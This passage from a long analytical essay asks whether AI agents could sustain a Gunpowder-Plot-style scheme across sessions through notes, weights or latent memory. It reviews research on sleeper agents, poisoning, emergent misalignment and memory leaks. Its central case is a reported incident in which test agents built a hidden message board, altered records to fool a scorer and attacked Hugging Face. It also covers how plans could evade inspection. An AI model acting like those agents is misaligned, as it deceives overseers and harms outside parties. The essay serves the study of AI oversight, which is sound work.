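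Finally, Otto consciously endorsed the information at some point, which is why it is in the notebook. When Claude Code writes notes for itself, an earlier instance at least judged them worth keeping, though nobody knows whether it did so consciously. Text from a user or an attacker fails this condition. Clark and Chalmers call the condition arguable, since people might acquire beliefs through memory tampering. Without it, a planted note could count as the agent's own belief once the agent relied on it.

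A short file of working facts could therefore reasonably count as an agent's memory in their sense. But Otto's case is about belief. He gets the address from his notebook, but his wish to see the exhibition doesn't come from it. Similarly, Clark argues that photographs and tattoos can add to what Leonard, the hero of *Memento*, knows, but Leonard wanted revenge before he took any notes. Clark and Chalmers mention only in passing that a desire might lie partly outside the head, with the example of a waiter who knows a regular customer's favourite meals. Otto's case is good support for the claim that notes can give an agent knowledge of a plan, but weak support for the claim that they can make it want the plan to succeed.

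The philosopher Kim Sterelny objects that a notebook lies in a shared space where other people can tamper with it. People have learned to guard against deception in what they see and read, but they mostly use their own memories without checking them. Clark replies that people also take much of what they see on trust, which stage magicians exploit. Sterelny's point matters in practice for AI agents, because an agent that checks its notes before relying on them is harder for an attacker to hijack. Checking also makes the notes less like Otto's notebook and gives an earlier instance less influence on the agent.

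### Whether it has to be the same agent

Philosophers disagree about what makes someone the same person over time, and the sides in this debate rely on two different answers. John Locke, writing in the 1690s, argued that it depends on consciousness of one's own past. On his account, Catesby in 1605 is the man who swore the oath in 1604 because he remembers swearing it. Remembering an oath is different from reading about it in a diary, so for Locke an AI instance that learns its history from a file is more like a stranger with someone else's diary.

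Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), thought that what matters is a chain of overlapping memories, intentions, beliefs and character traits, and he counted the links even if they had an unusual cause. He also argued that one person could in principle divide into two, each continuous with the original, and that it would be a mistake to worry about which was really the same person. Parfit's view suits a model with hundreds of instances much better. It makes continuity a matter of degree, and a notes file could supply some of it.

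A recent proposal asks for a good deal more than a file. Natangelo (2025), in *The Narrative Continuity Test*, sets five requirements for an AI system to count as the same conversation partner over time:

- Situated memory means that the system brings up an important fact when it becomes relevant. If a user mentions a food allergy in one session, the system should allow for it when planning meals four sessions later, without a reminder.
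- Goal persistence means that it keeps its aims until it achieves them or openly revises them, and does not drop accuracy or safety to please the user.
- Autonomous self-correction means that it notices its own mistakes and that its corrections last.
- Stylistic and semantic stability means that its manner and its stated positions don't drift without a reason.
- Persona and role continuity means that it stays within its declared role. An assistant that has said it doesn't diagnose or prescribe should not later recommend an antibiotic.

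Natangelo considers each requirement necessary and none sufficient. He calls the memory of current chat products "theatrical" because a program feeds old text back to a model that has retained nothing. He doesn't expect larger models or longer contexts to solve this. The test is a conceptual framework without scores or pass marks. Its most pessimistic claims about memory look somewhat dated, since agents with notes now complete tasks that depend on facts from earlier sessions, though not reliably.

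A bigger difficulty for the comparison with plotters is that Natangelo describes a trustworthy conversation partner, which a plotter doesn't have to be. Guy Fawkes changed his name and occupation to suit the plot. A system that abandoned its safety goals to steal card details, and kept stealing them for a year, would fail the test on goal persistence even though it had pursued the theft all year.

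A long plan may not need a single continuing agent. An army can carry out a plan years after the officers who drew it up have retired, because their successors follow the orders on file. A series of obedient instances could likewise carry out a harmful plan that none of them had formed. The argument about records therefore does not show that such a plan would fail, but it gives some reason to expect that people could stop it more easily. An instance with no commitment of its own may drop or report the plan once somebody questions it.

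### What the weights can do without notes

People who stress the weights start from the fact that all instances of a model are copies. In an essay on AI welfare, the research organisation Rethink Priorities compares a chatbot to an agency of cloned writers. A different clone may write each line of a script, and the customer can't tell because every clone goes through the same process. Instances might continue one another's plan in the same way if each would work out the same plan from its input.

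How well this works depends on how many plans look attractive. Suppose an instance picks plan i with probability pᵢ, and k instances choose separately from the same starting information, with no notes. The chance that they all pick the same plan is

A = Σ pᵢᵏ

If one plan is the obvious choice and each instance picks it 90% of the time, ten instances will all pick it about 35% of the time. If five plans are equally attractive, the chance that all ten pick the same one is 5 × 0.2¹⁰, or about one in two million. Real instances also see different inputs, which makes agreement less likely. However, an instance that finds unfinished work, such as a nearly complete copy of a customer database, could guess what someone was doing and carry on, although in that case the copy is serving as a record.

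A fixed rule, such as "act when condition C appears", is a much simpler arrangement. Every instance has the rule, so none of them needs to remember it or agree with the others about it. In January 2024, "Sleeper Agents", a paper led by Anthropic researchers, showed that a model deliberately trained to follow such a rule could keep it through standard safety training. A few months later, Anthropic reported that fairly simple measurements of these models' internal activity could reveal when one was about to misbehave. In 2025, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a trigger in models of several sizes, though the trigger only made them produce gibberish. Researchers planted the rules on purpose in all of these studies, so the results don't show how often training would produce one by accident.

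A rule of this kind would be enough for a man who changes only once he has power. It would work even with delays, since a rule to act "when Parliament opens" would not have needed revising each time the opening was postponed.

Such a rule would have been little use for the rest of the Gunpowder Plot, because it can't keep count of barrels. One session might find that the powder had spoiled, but the next wouldn't know, so nobody would plan a replacement. The instances might all tell the same general lie, because they have the same weights, but none could repeat the particular story another had told the searchers the day before. They would also have to judge from a single input whether the moment had come. Unlike a conspirator with a memory, a stateless instance can't compare a suspiciously good opportunity with how things looked last week, so testers have a chance to expose it with a staged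 scene, provided they guess what condition C is.

So an AI system that keeps only its weights between sessions is best suited to a betrayal it can complete in one session, such as leaking a file or approving a fraudulent payment, which forgetting never did much to prevent.

### Swapping the notes and the model

The online shop's agent, which left a note telling later sessions to copy customers' card details, is a useful test of both arguments. Suppose the operator copies the agent's notes to another machine running a different model, then deletes them from the first machine and restarts the original model. Which machine, if either, now has the plot?

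Some engineers would look for the agent on the machine with the notes. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) defines a persistent agent by its identity, memory and code, and treats the model as a replaceable part. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) describes Ada, an agent that runs on Claude Sonnet. A program supplies Ada's identity at every call, including a fixed opening statement and eleven values, and the design would work with another model. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) gives a reason to look at the other machine. It reports that the same model, given the same transcript, rebuilds almost exactly the same internal states even on a different server, while a different model does not.

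The available experiments on swapped models involve ordinary tasks. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, had one model start a series of linked jobs, such as buying products that had to work together within a budget. Partway through, another model took over with the full history. The researchers measured how far the newcomer adopted its predecessor's habits:

π = (habit after the swap − newcomer's usual habit) / (predecessor's habit − newcomer's usual habit)

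A π of 0 means no change, and a π of 1 means the newcomer now behaves like its predecessor. If the newcomer normally types four-word searches, its predecessor typed ten-word ones, and the newcomer now types eight-word ones, π is (8 − 4)/(10 − 4), or 0.67.

Habits did carry over. On the shopping tasks, a model with 27 billion weights normally checked its work and referred to the budget more often than a model with 4 billion. After inheriting the small model's history, it did both almost as rarely as the small model. The small model picked up better habits from the large one, and its success rate on the shopping tasks rose by about 35 percentage points. Success rates still shifted in the same directions when Choi and colleagues compared only runs with the same record of successes and failures before the swap.

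The small model's scores depended heavily on the form of the history. Across three kinds of task, it averaged 28.6% with the large model's full history, 12.5% when the researchers removed the written reasoning, and 14.7% when they replaced the history with summaries. Editing the history reduced the transfer of habits but also removed useful information, and either or both may have lowered the scores. A notes file is closer to a summary than to a full transcript, so it would probably pass on less of the old model's way of working. How often a model checks a budget is also weak evidence of whether it would steal card details, because training gives it no particular reason to resist a new way of shopping.

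Plain facts survive a change of model fairly well, depending on which model wrote the notes. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) had two small models read each other's notes. One was 9.91 percentage points more accurate with the other's notes than with its own, while the other was 13.28 points less accurate. In a preliminary check, one model's notes had kept 85.6% of the necessary evidence and the other's 64.5%, which probably explains much of the difference. Their planned test for a general penalty from using another model's notes did not pass. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) found that coding agents did better with another model's notes than with none, and best with their own.

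Applied to the stolen card details, these results suggest roughly the following.

| | Same model, notes deleted | Different model, given the notes |
|---|---|---|
| The aim | Returns if training produced it; otherwise gone | Present as text, but the new model may refuse it |
| Progress | Lost, except for what shows in the shop's own systems | Kept |
| The cover story | Only lies the model would tell in any case | Kept in as much detail as the notes contain |
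| Habits of work | Unchanged | Partly the old model's, especially with a full transcript |

Repeated runs would show which column matters more. As an invented example, suppose the original agent, with its notes, copies the card details in 80 of 100 runs. If the same model does so in 3 runs without the notes, and the different model does so in 70 with them, the plan is in the notes. If those figures are 75 and 5 instead, the plan is in the weights, and deleting the notes would barely reduce the copying. The operator would also need to test the different model without the notes, in case it copies card details anyway.

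So neither argument is right about every plot. If training has given every instance the same aim, memory doesn't decide whether the aim persists. Memory does decide it in Mallen's scenario, because the aim arises in one unusual session and would end with that session if the instance had nowhere to write it down. Leonard's arrangement, with the aim in his head and the details on paper, is the closest to Catesby's. If a model worked that way, deleting its notes would force the plot to start over but wouldn't end it. Replacing the model might end the plot even with every note intact, if the new model read the instruction about the card details and refused.

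## Do aims pass from one session to the next?

Memory can carry facts, habits and aims between sessions, and only some of these would help a plotter. When the agent was moving an online shop to a new payment provider, a later session might have read that gift cards fail because of a rounding error, which is a fact, or copied an earlier session's habit of skipping the slow tests. An aim would have passed between sessions if the later one had found an instruction to keep spare copies of customers' card details and carried it out. To resemble Catesby, the agent would also have to form that aim without anyone planting it, and hide it from the operator. Researchers have good evidence that facts and habits persist, some evidence about aims, and very little about hidden aims that nobody induced.

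### Facts that turn up in the wrong place

Experiments with refunds and software settings have shown that agents can use a fact from an earlier session. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether agents become less safe as they store more such facts, with no attacker involved. In one example, an AI assistant at a medical practice stores notes about a patient's diabetes treatment and her family's heart problems. Months later, another diabetic patient asks about medication, and the assistant includes the first patient's details in its reply.

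This kind of harm is hard to measure because the work changes over time along with the memory. The researchers first ran agents on 1,867 emails from one mailbox at Enron, the American energy company, covering January 2000 to August 2001. Unsafe replies accumulated both for an agent with memory and for one without. Enron was heading for collapse, and its emails were becoming more numerous and more sensitive.

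So they designed a test in which only the memory changed. They saved a copy of an agent's memory after every 200 interactions, then gave each copy the same 40 requests without letting it store anything new. They also gave every request to the same model with no memory. An unsafe reply counted against memory only if the model's reply without memory was safe and the unsafe content matched something in the store. The rate after ℓ interactions is

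q(ℓ) = requests with an unsafe reply caused by memory / all requests

The study tested two kinds of agent. The first was an office assistant that handled emails, memos and scheduling for an invented medical practice, an invented university registrar and real Enron mailboxes. This assistant ran with eight different memory designs. With the designs that kept material longest and searched it most widely, q rose to between about 0.3 and 0.5 in the invented offices, or 12 to 20 of the 40 requests. With a short-term memory that returned only the latest items, q stayed flat, mostly between 0.1 and 0.2. On the Enron mailboxes, q was lower, at about 0.05 to 0.15, but followed the same pattern.

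Summaries caused some of the problems. In one case, the assistant read emails about two employees' severance payments, £15,000 and £25,000, and stored the amounts as a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, it promised £20,000, a figure in none of the emails.

The rise could have come from the order of events, with one mistake leading to the next. To check, the researchers shuffled the history in blocks of 50 interactions, and then shuffled it completely. The rates still rose with the amount of memory, although one design, which arranges memories in a tree, did much less harm after the complete shuffle. They concluded that the accumulated content mattered more than its order. Order matters more in a plot such as Catesby's, which ran for eighteen months, because each step depends on the ones before it.

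The rates are too high to represent everyday use. The researchers built a stress test from requests that had caused at least one memory design to fail in a trial run. A random sample of requests gave lower rates with the same upward trend. The researchers also used a language model to judge the replies. When a person checked 855 pairs of replies, they agreed with only 81 of the 161 violations the model had attributed to memory and found none that it had missed, so the true rates could be about half those reported.

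Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that the judge's mistakes can't explain the upward trend, because the error rate doesn't depend on how much memory an agent has. But in their own data, the judge wrongly flagged 16.5% of the safe replies that drew on memory and 4.5% of those that did not. If seeing some memory makes the judge more likely to flag a safe reply, seeing more might raise the error rate further and explain part of the trend.

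### Habits that nobody meant to teach

Tests of the second kind of agent didn't have that problem, because the researchers could detect mistakes without a judge. These agents, such as OpenClaw, keep their memory in plain text files. Suppose a developer asks one for a script that checks whether a service is working. The agent writes the script and saves a note on how to run the check. When the developer asks for the check again in a later session, the agent exposes passwords by following its note.

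The researchers put unique fake passwords in the agents' environment, then searched the replies, files and logs for them. They ran 20 such tasks on OpenClaw and a similar system called SecLaw. Each task's note stayed the same in every run, but the agent's memory also held 0, 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 tokens of routine material from unrelated work.

The agents exposed a password more often as the amount of unrelated material grew, in all seven combinations of model and platform that the researchers tried. Claude Haiku 4.5 got worse fastest and Claude Opus 4.6 slowest. GPT-5.4's rate levelled off at 2 of 20 tasks (0.10) on OpenClaw and reached 6 of 20 (0.30) on SecLaw, a difference of only four tasks. None of the agents ever pointed out that the routine was unsafe.

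The researchers offer two explanations. Safety instructions may have less influence when they make up a smaller part of what the model reads, and a long record of routine work with passwords and settings may make careless handling seem normal. The results fit both explanations. Either way, the agent was not trying to expose anything. It repeated a procedure that an earlier session had recorded in good faith, and it became less careful as its memory grew.

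In that case a bad habit persisted, which agrees with earlier findings. Agents kept filling in a calendar field that no longer worked, and models that took over another model's job picked up its shopping habits. None of these habits involves an aim, but they matter to the argument about plotters because an operator who tests an agent with an empty memory may learn little about how careful it will be after six months of work.

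The researchers also built a monitor for the office assistants. Before the model replied, the monitor compared each request with the text retrieved for it, looking for mismatches such as one patient's details alongside another patient's question. It caught 97.0% of violations in the medical practice and 98.4% at the registrar's office, but judging from its overall scores, about half of its warnings, or somewhat more, were false alarms. A stored aim need not produce a mismatch, because a plotter would write notes that fit the job.

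Memory can change a chatbot's manner as well as an agent's working habits, as OpenAI's review of its flattering ChatGPT update suggested. This is plausible, since a chatbot that has stored what pleases a user can draw on it to flatter them. Any flattery that came from stored text should also stop when the user turns memory off, whereas a trait in the weights would remain. A more flattering manner is an unwelcome change of persona, but it is very different from a goal that ChatGPT was keeping for later.

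### Aims that researchers supplied

Passing on an aim takes more than passing on a fact, because a later session must act on the aim, perhaps against its training. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) reports that later agents sometimes carried out aims written down by earlier agents that the researchers had deliberately made misaligned. Reviewing the notes reduced this but did not eliminate it. The finding bears on *a*, the chance that a reader adopts the aim, in the earlier formula for how an aim might spread. It does not show how often an ordinary agent would form such an aim.

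### The message board at OpenAI

In July 2026, many agents at OpenAI pursued an aim that nobody had given them. The company was measuring its models' hacking skills with a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate each one from the others. ExploitGym's creators estimated that 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible to complete in the intended way. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for one another.

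OpenAI let two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher investigate on its premises for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They seem to have been looking mainly for clues about the automatic scorer so they could trick it into passing them.

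Nobody had set out to make these agents misaligned. About 95% ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. As the investigators understand it, the research model was not built specially to display dangerous behaviour. But OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards so that the tests would show the models' full abilities.

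The clearest case of one agent continuing another's work began on the morning of 9 July. The agent that had started the main board was running low on its computing allowance. A new agent with the same task and a much larger allowance introduced itself and asked for the older agent's notes. The older agent posted a file of findings and unfinished projects. The new agent called the older one its predecessor in its reasoning, and it skipped a check that the file listed as done. It then became one of the main organisers and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active.

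The record could also outlast an agent's own memory. The test environment reset from time to time, which returned an agent to an earlier state but left its posts on the board, including those it no longer remembered writing.

Customs also spread through the board. On 9 July one agent set up a personal mailbox, which nobody used. A few hours later another agent did the same, apparently without having seen the first attempt, and others copied it. By 13 July agents had begun to worry about impersonation, and at least 19 started signing their messages cryptographically. A later set of agents rediscovered the board and adopted signing from what they found there. They had joined after the period under investigation, so Wijk and colleagues did not examine what else they inherited.

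Agents often understood messages that seemed far too terse for an outsider to follow. The investigators suggest this is because the agents were instances of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. If so, shared weights made the written record more useful to the agents than its words alone would suggest.

### What the agents passed on

It is less clear that the board passed on an aim. Each agent with an impossible task already had a reason to fool the scorer, which was to pass its own test, so it did not need a message to give it the idea. The board gave these agents progress, methods and a division of labour.

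The attack on Hugging Face is better evidence. Few agents would have arrived at it alone, yet it became the main activity on the board within a day of the first break-in. The investigators looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started, and more than 90% joined in. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but thought it would help the group. So a particular harmful aim passed in writing from a few agents to several hundred others, who acted on it.

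One OpenAI researcher said this readiness might have arisen because the company had trained the agents to cooperate with other agents in some settings. The agents may therefore have taken requests on the board as instructions. If so, they were more like soldiers following orders than like Catesby's friends, who had each sworn an oath.

Some agents also helped others when they had nothing to gain. In the argument about spreading aims, Mallen assumes that an instance with a short-term goal has little reason to influence later ones. Several of these agents had short-term goals but still arranged for information to reach the others after their own runs had ended. In its reasoning, one called this altruistic. Others risked failing their own tasks by running experiments for the group, sometimes after another agent had pressed them to volunteer. If such behaviour is common, *w*, the chance that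 an instance writes something down for its successors, may be higher than Mallen's reasoning suggests, even for ordinary goals.

But their loyalty had limits. The agent that first proposed one of these experiments dropped its own version minutes before handing in its work because it judged the risk to its own result too great.

Most of the agents were also running at the same time, many for several days, so much of what happened was conversation between active agents, and only part of it was one session taking over from another that had ended. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that the investigators' analysis ranked as the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators could not establish why. The board still held the stopped agents' messages, but the attack lost most of its momentum. The investigators attributed this partly to the loss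 of agents and partly to the attack's failure to reveal anything useful about the scorer. A written plan was evidently not enough to keep hundreds of agents at work once its organisers had gone and the attack was not producing useful results.

### When people noticed

The board was text, and OpenAI staff had seen an earlier version of it weeks before the attack. The dates below come from the investigators, OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

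| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training began to leave notes for one another | |
| Around 26 May | Agents used the notes to help them reach the internet | An internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board |
| 27 June | Agents were exploring OpenAI's research network | A monitoring tool raised an alert; responders traced the activity to the board, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
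| 4–6 July | Heavy use by agents brought down the system that held the board | OpenAI took the system offline and replaced it, which erased the messages |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed the tests |
| 8 July | Agents started new boards | |
| 11–13 July | About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut the agents out |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
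| 19 July | Agents broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI detected suspicious activity |
| 20 July | | OpenAI connected its agents with the attack, told Hugging Face and began to contain them |
| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed its part publicly |

Hugging Face caught the attack before OpenAI did. OpenAI made the connection 55 days after its staff first saw an agent using a message board, and 12 days after agents began the new boards. It says that in early July the leaders responsible for incidents did not yet know about the board or understand its significance. It also concedes that, in hindsight, some early signs could have led to a quicker response.

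At OpenAI, somebody came across the text more than six weeks before the attack, and the agents still carried on. This casts some doubt on Anthropic's February argument that somebody would probably come across a plan spreading in plain text in time to stop it, although that argument was about Anthropic's own monitoring, and OpenAI's test environment had different arrangements.

The earlier formula for catching a dangerous note covers only the steps up to a reviewer recognising a problem. It needs another factor, *s*, for the chance that anyone then acts. If the same few people make the same judgment each time, the chance of stopping a plot can't exceed *s*, however many messages they read.

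### After OpenAI erased the board

OpenAI replaced the system on 6 July, which amounted to a rough version of the test in which an operator deletes an agent's notes and restarts the same model. The tests resumed the next day, and by the evening of 8 July there were two new boards.

One explanation is that the habit was in the weights. OpenAI says the agents that built the new board were trained while the earlier board existed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company also found that models in training had sometimes earned rewards after using unintended methods, which can strengthen the behaviour.

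Another explanation is that agents in the same position came up with the same idea independently. The agent that started the main board gave no sign of knowing about an earlier one. It decided that its task was impossible, noticed other agents working in the same system, and thought of leaving them a message. It was also unaware that others had set up a different board about five hours before. The records don't show whether training had made the idea more likely to occur to it.

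On either explanation, deleting the notes delayed the agents but did not end the behaviour. They had gained administrator control of the shared system by 26 June, before the reset, and regained it only towards the end of the period the investigators examined. The missing notes account for only part of this delay, because OpenAI had also repaired the weakness the agents had used.

Agents could benefit from earlier work without receiving any message. Axios reported that in a separate test on 19 July, a model found access that previous agents had left behind and used it to gain more. A human plotter who left his tools behind would similarly help his successors, whether or not he meant to.

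### Whether the agents were hiding anything

These agents did try to conceal their actions, but mainly from an automatic scorer. At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' records showed a clear interest in altering the record of their own actions. About 7% altered parts of it, in what appeared to be small trials. Whenever the investigators found an agent's explanation for this, its aim was to fool the scorer rather than a person.

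OpenAI's version of the test did not check the agents' records for cheating. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to produce correct answers, and they could have submitted those answers and passed. But they believed that the scorer would read their records and fail them if they had obtained the answer by cheating, so hundreds of them spent days preparing to deceive it.

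The agents were much less guarded elsewhere. They discussed cheating openly on the board and in their reasoning, and showed little interest in hiding that reasoning even though a scorer might have read it. Unlike Guy Fawkes, who used a false name with everyone outside the plot, they had a cover story for only one reader and left the truth where the others could read it.

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and estimate that they had a little over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on the board. They could not rule out subtler tampering they had missed. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to review the material. They found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they warn that it may have made the agents look better coordinated or more innocent than they were.

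The agents pursued an aim that nobody had given them, kept it going for days through a written record, and concealed some of what they did. They wanted to pass a test before their allowance ran out and started cheating as soon as they saw how, so they did not show the patience of a long plot. The investigators' terms of reference did not cover whether the same models would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, or how the behaviour had developed in training. Those questions matter more for the comparison with Catesby, who for a year and a half avoided giving the authorities any reason to search under the House of Lords.

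## Can people read what is stored, and will that last?

OpenAI's experience with its agents' message board showed that a memory can be readable without protecting anyone. Whether people can inspect a memory depends on whether it is text, who has access to it, whether anyone reads it, and whether its wording reveals its effect on the model.

| Store | Is it text? | Who has access? | Does anyone look? | Does the wording reveal the effect? |
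|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent's notes file | Yes | Whoever runs the agent | Only if the operator makes a habit of it | Usually, for plain instructions |
| ChatGPT's hidden user profile of 2025 | Yes | OpenAI, and users who coaxed the chatbot into printing it | A few curious users did | Only partly |
| A context compacted in encrypted form | Probably | The company that holds the key | Developers can't, and OpenAI's guide doesn't mention any checks | Outsiders can't tell |
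| A vector store | Usually, with numbers beside the text | Whoever runs the system | Only if the operator makes a habit of it | Partly, because the numbers determine when an entry comes up |
| A change to the weights | No | Whoever holds the weights | Testers look at behaviour instead | There is no wording |

### What a reader of the notes can miss

Anyone who can open files on the agent's computer can read its notes, but it is harder to learn which notes led to a particular action. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, describes the work on auditing as sparse and shallow. If the system kept no history of where each note came from, an auditor can read the current notes but has to guess which one led to the action.

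Deleted entries cause a similar problem. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), a paper on AI companions, points out that users who can open a companion's memory see only what it holds at that moment, not what the program has discarded. The online shop's agent could write its instruction about card details on Monday, follow it on Tuesday and delete it on Wednesday. An operator who first looked on Thursday would find no trace of the instruction unless the company had kept old versions of the file.

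Even someone who reads a complete file may not be able to tell what it will make a model do. Nobody reading Willison's ChatGPT profile would have predicted that a line about his home town would lead ChatGPT to add a sign to a picture of his dog. That was harmless, but Redwood Research warns that instances might easily pass on misaligned goals in innocent-looking text. It cites emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues found in early 2025 when they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers about a fifth of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code, and sometimes argued that AI should enslave humans. Someone reading the training examples would have seen only bad code. But training changes a model much more deeply than a note in its context does, so the experiment doesn't show that a notes file could have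 the same effect.

A more direct approach is to check what each memory did. *MemoSync* (2026) describes a tool that helps programmers review a coding agent's work by giving each memory the agent received one of four verdicts: the agent violated it, it shaped what the agent did, it did not apply, or it had no visible effect. In one example, a programmer, Ben, has a stored rule about how to record payments. The agent charges a test order as 12.5, and the tool reports a violation. Ben makes the rule mandatory for the next run, and the agent records 1250 cents.

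The reviewer is a separate branch of the conversation in the same coding agent, so it may miss the same things the agent misses. METR had a similar concern about Anthropic's monitors. The reviewer can also judge only what has happened so far. An instruction to copy card details at the end of the month would presumably count as "not applicable" on all other days.

### Encrypted summaries

A compaction summary like the one for the shop's payment job is easy to read, but the version OpenAI provides to developers isn't. A developer sets a limit, such as 200,000 tokens, and when a conversation passes it, OpenAI's servers shorten the context and return an encrypted item in place of what they removed. OpenAI's documentation describes the item as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, a thread on the company's developer forum, quotes a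 fuller description of one version of the feature. In that version, the user's messages stay word for word, and the encrypted item replaces the model's replies, its reasoning, its use of tools and the results.

The documentation also calls the item a "summary", so it probably contains text, though OpenAI doesn't say so outright. Developers can keep their own copies of the messages and tool results that went into it. But they can't see the model's reasoning or what the item keeps, which would matter most if the model had a plan.

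The feature also works for customers who have arranged for OpenAI to keep none of their data. The developer then has the only lasting copy, which only OpenAI can decrypt. OpenAI's servers have to decrypt the item each time the model uses it, so the company could check it at that point, but the documentation doesn't specify whether it does. Bifrost's *Compact context*, a guide to software that passes requests to different AI providers, lists xAI and Microsoft's Azure service as also supporting the format.

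In 1586 Anthony Babington and Mary, Queen of Scots, exchanged letters in cipher about killing Elizabeth I. Thomas Phelippes, a codebreaker who worked for Elizabeth's spymaster, deciphered them, and both correspondents were executed within seven months. Modern encryption can't be broken that way, so anyone who wants to inspect an encrypted compacted context needs the cooperation of the company that made it.

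### Vector stores

A vector store normally keeps each note's text beside its embedding, so an operator can read the notes, but it is less clear why the program retrieved one note and not another. *Memory-Orchestrated Semantic System (MOSS)* (2026) describes a memory in daily use since May 2025 that finds text with ordinary database queries and logs each query. A reader can find out what the system retrieved for any answer, which query found it and how the system weighted it. According to the paper, no known embedding-based memory allows this. That seems slightly unfair, since a program can also log similarity scores, but a score of 0.96 doesn't show why a note was retrieved as clearly as a query for "refunds since March" does.

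An operator who only searches the store may also miss things. A search for "card details" might not find a note that calls them "the blue folder". *MemAudit* (2026) measures how much a memory reveals, both when the whole store is available and when only the top search results are. It gives simulated users hidden characteristics, lets an agent work for them, and then tries to reconstruct those characteristics from what the agent stored.

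If someone deletes the text and keeps only its numerical embeddings, the contents may still be recoverable. In 2023 John Morris and colleagues showed that a program could reconstruct 92% of short passages (32 tokens) word for word from their embeddings. The program had to be trained for one particular embedding model, and longer passages are harder to reconstruct.

### How well investigators read people

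The human counterpart of an AI's notes file is a diary or a set of messages, and investigators have always read those. People who say that an AI's memory can be read but a human mind can't are often comparing the AI's files with a person's thoughts. Nobody seems to have counted how often investigators depend on what plotters wrote down, but some figures give an idea. The European Commission estimated in 2018 that electronic evidence, which includes phone records as well as anything a suspect wrote, was relevant in about 85% of criminal investigations. Paul Gill and colleagues (2014) studied 119 lone-actor terrorists and found that 59% had produced letters or public statements about their beliefs beforehand, and that 64% had told friends or family what they intended. None of these figures measures how often the writing gave the plotter away.

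Without a record, investigators have to judge whether someone is telling the truth, and people are bad at this. Bond and DePaulo (2006) combined experiments in which nearly 25,000 people made such judgements. The participants were right 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%, and recognised 47% of lies and 61% of truths.

Judges this accurate are even less useful when liars are rare. If ten people out of a thousand were lying, the judges would catch about five of them and wrongly accuse about 386 of the other 990, so only about 1% of those accused would be liars. In 2008 Bond and DePaulo reported that individuals hardly differ in this skill, which makes it pointless to look for a gifted interrogator.

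Evidence helps people detect lies much more than talent does. Maria Hartwig and colleagues (2006) had police trainees question students, some of whom had committed a mock theft. Half the trainees had learned to hold back the evidence until the suspect had given an account that it might contradict. They judged 85% of the suspects correctly, compared with 56% for the untrained half. An operator can similarly check an agent's notes against a log of its actions.

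So on a fair comparison the advantage over human plotters is smaller but remains, because an agent that starts each session afresh has to write down more of any plot than Catesby did. That advantage lasts only as long as the files are text.

### Saved attention caches

The alternative closest to existing products is a saved attention cache. For each token a model reads, it computes lists of numbers, called keys and values, that it uses to find and draw on that token when processing later ones. Engineers call the collection a KV cache. If a program saves the cache, the model can continue later without the delay of rereading the text.

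Kfir and Kfir (2026), in *KV-LTM*, propose keeping such a cache for every session a user has with a personal assistant. To answer a question, the program would load the caches of earlier sessions one at a time, run the question against each and combine the answers. This would let the model work from the whole session instead of a summary. They cite a test of 97 questions in which GPT-4o answered 91.8% correctly when it had the users' full history, while ChatGPT, running the same model with its own memory feature, answered 57.7% correctly. That feature has changed completely since, and the test doesn't prove that memory caused the whole difference.

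The main drawback is the storage required. They calculate that at 30,000 tokens a day, a year of caches would take between 0.34 and 3.6 terabytes for each user, depending on the model. The same conversations take about 49 megabytes as text, so the caches are roughly 7,000 to 73,000 times as large.

People can learn everything that went into these caches by reading the original text, provided the company keeps that text and doesn't compress or alter the cache afterwards. In principle, a model with a restored cache responds exactly as it would if it had just read the text, as long as its weights and instructions are the same. Kfir and Kfir's design keeps the text as the master copy and falls back on it when the model changes, but they haven't yet measured how well the design answers questions. AI companies already keep caches for minutes or hours to make repeated prompts cheaper, but using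 them as a lasting memory was still a research proposal in November 2026.

### Latent memory modules

Other designs replace the text with data that the model can use but people can't read. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) defines latent memory as information carried in a model's internal representations instead of in readable tokens. It suggests that latent memory can preserve finer detail than text and cause less delay.

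*Memorilla* (Fallahpour, Idehpour and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that turns each document, such as an old conversation, into an embedding and stores it. When a question arrives, a trained module compares it with every stored embedding and produces 16 lists of numbers. The program puts these "memory tokens" in front of the question, where words would normally go. The main model, a fairly small one called Qwen3-8B, then answers without seeing the documents, and its own weights stay the same.

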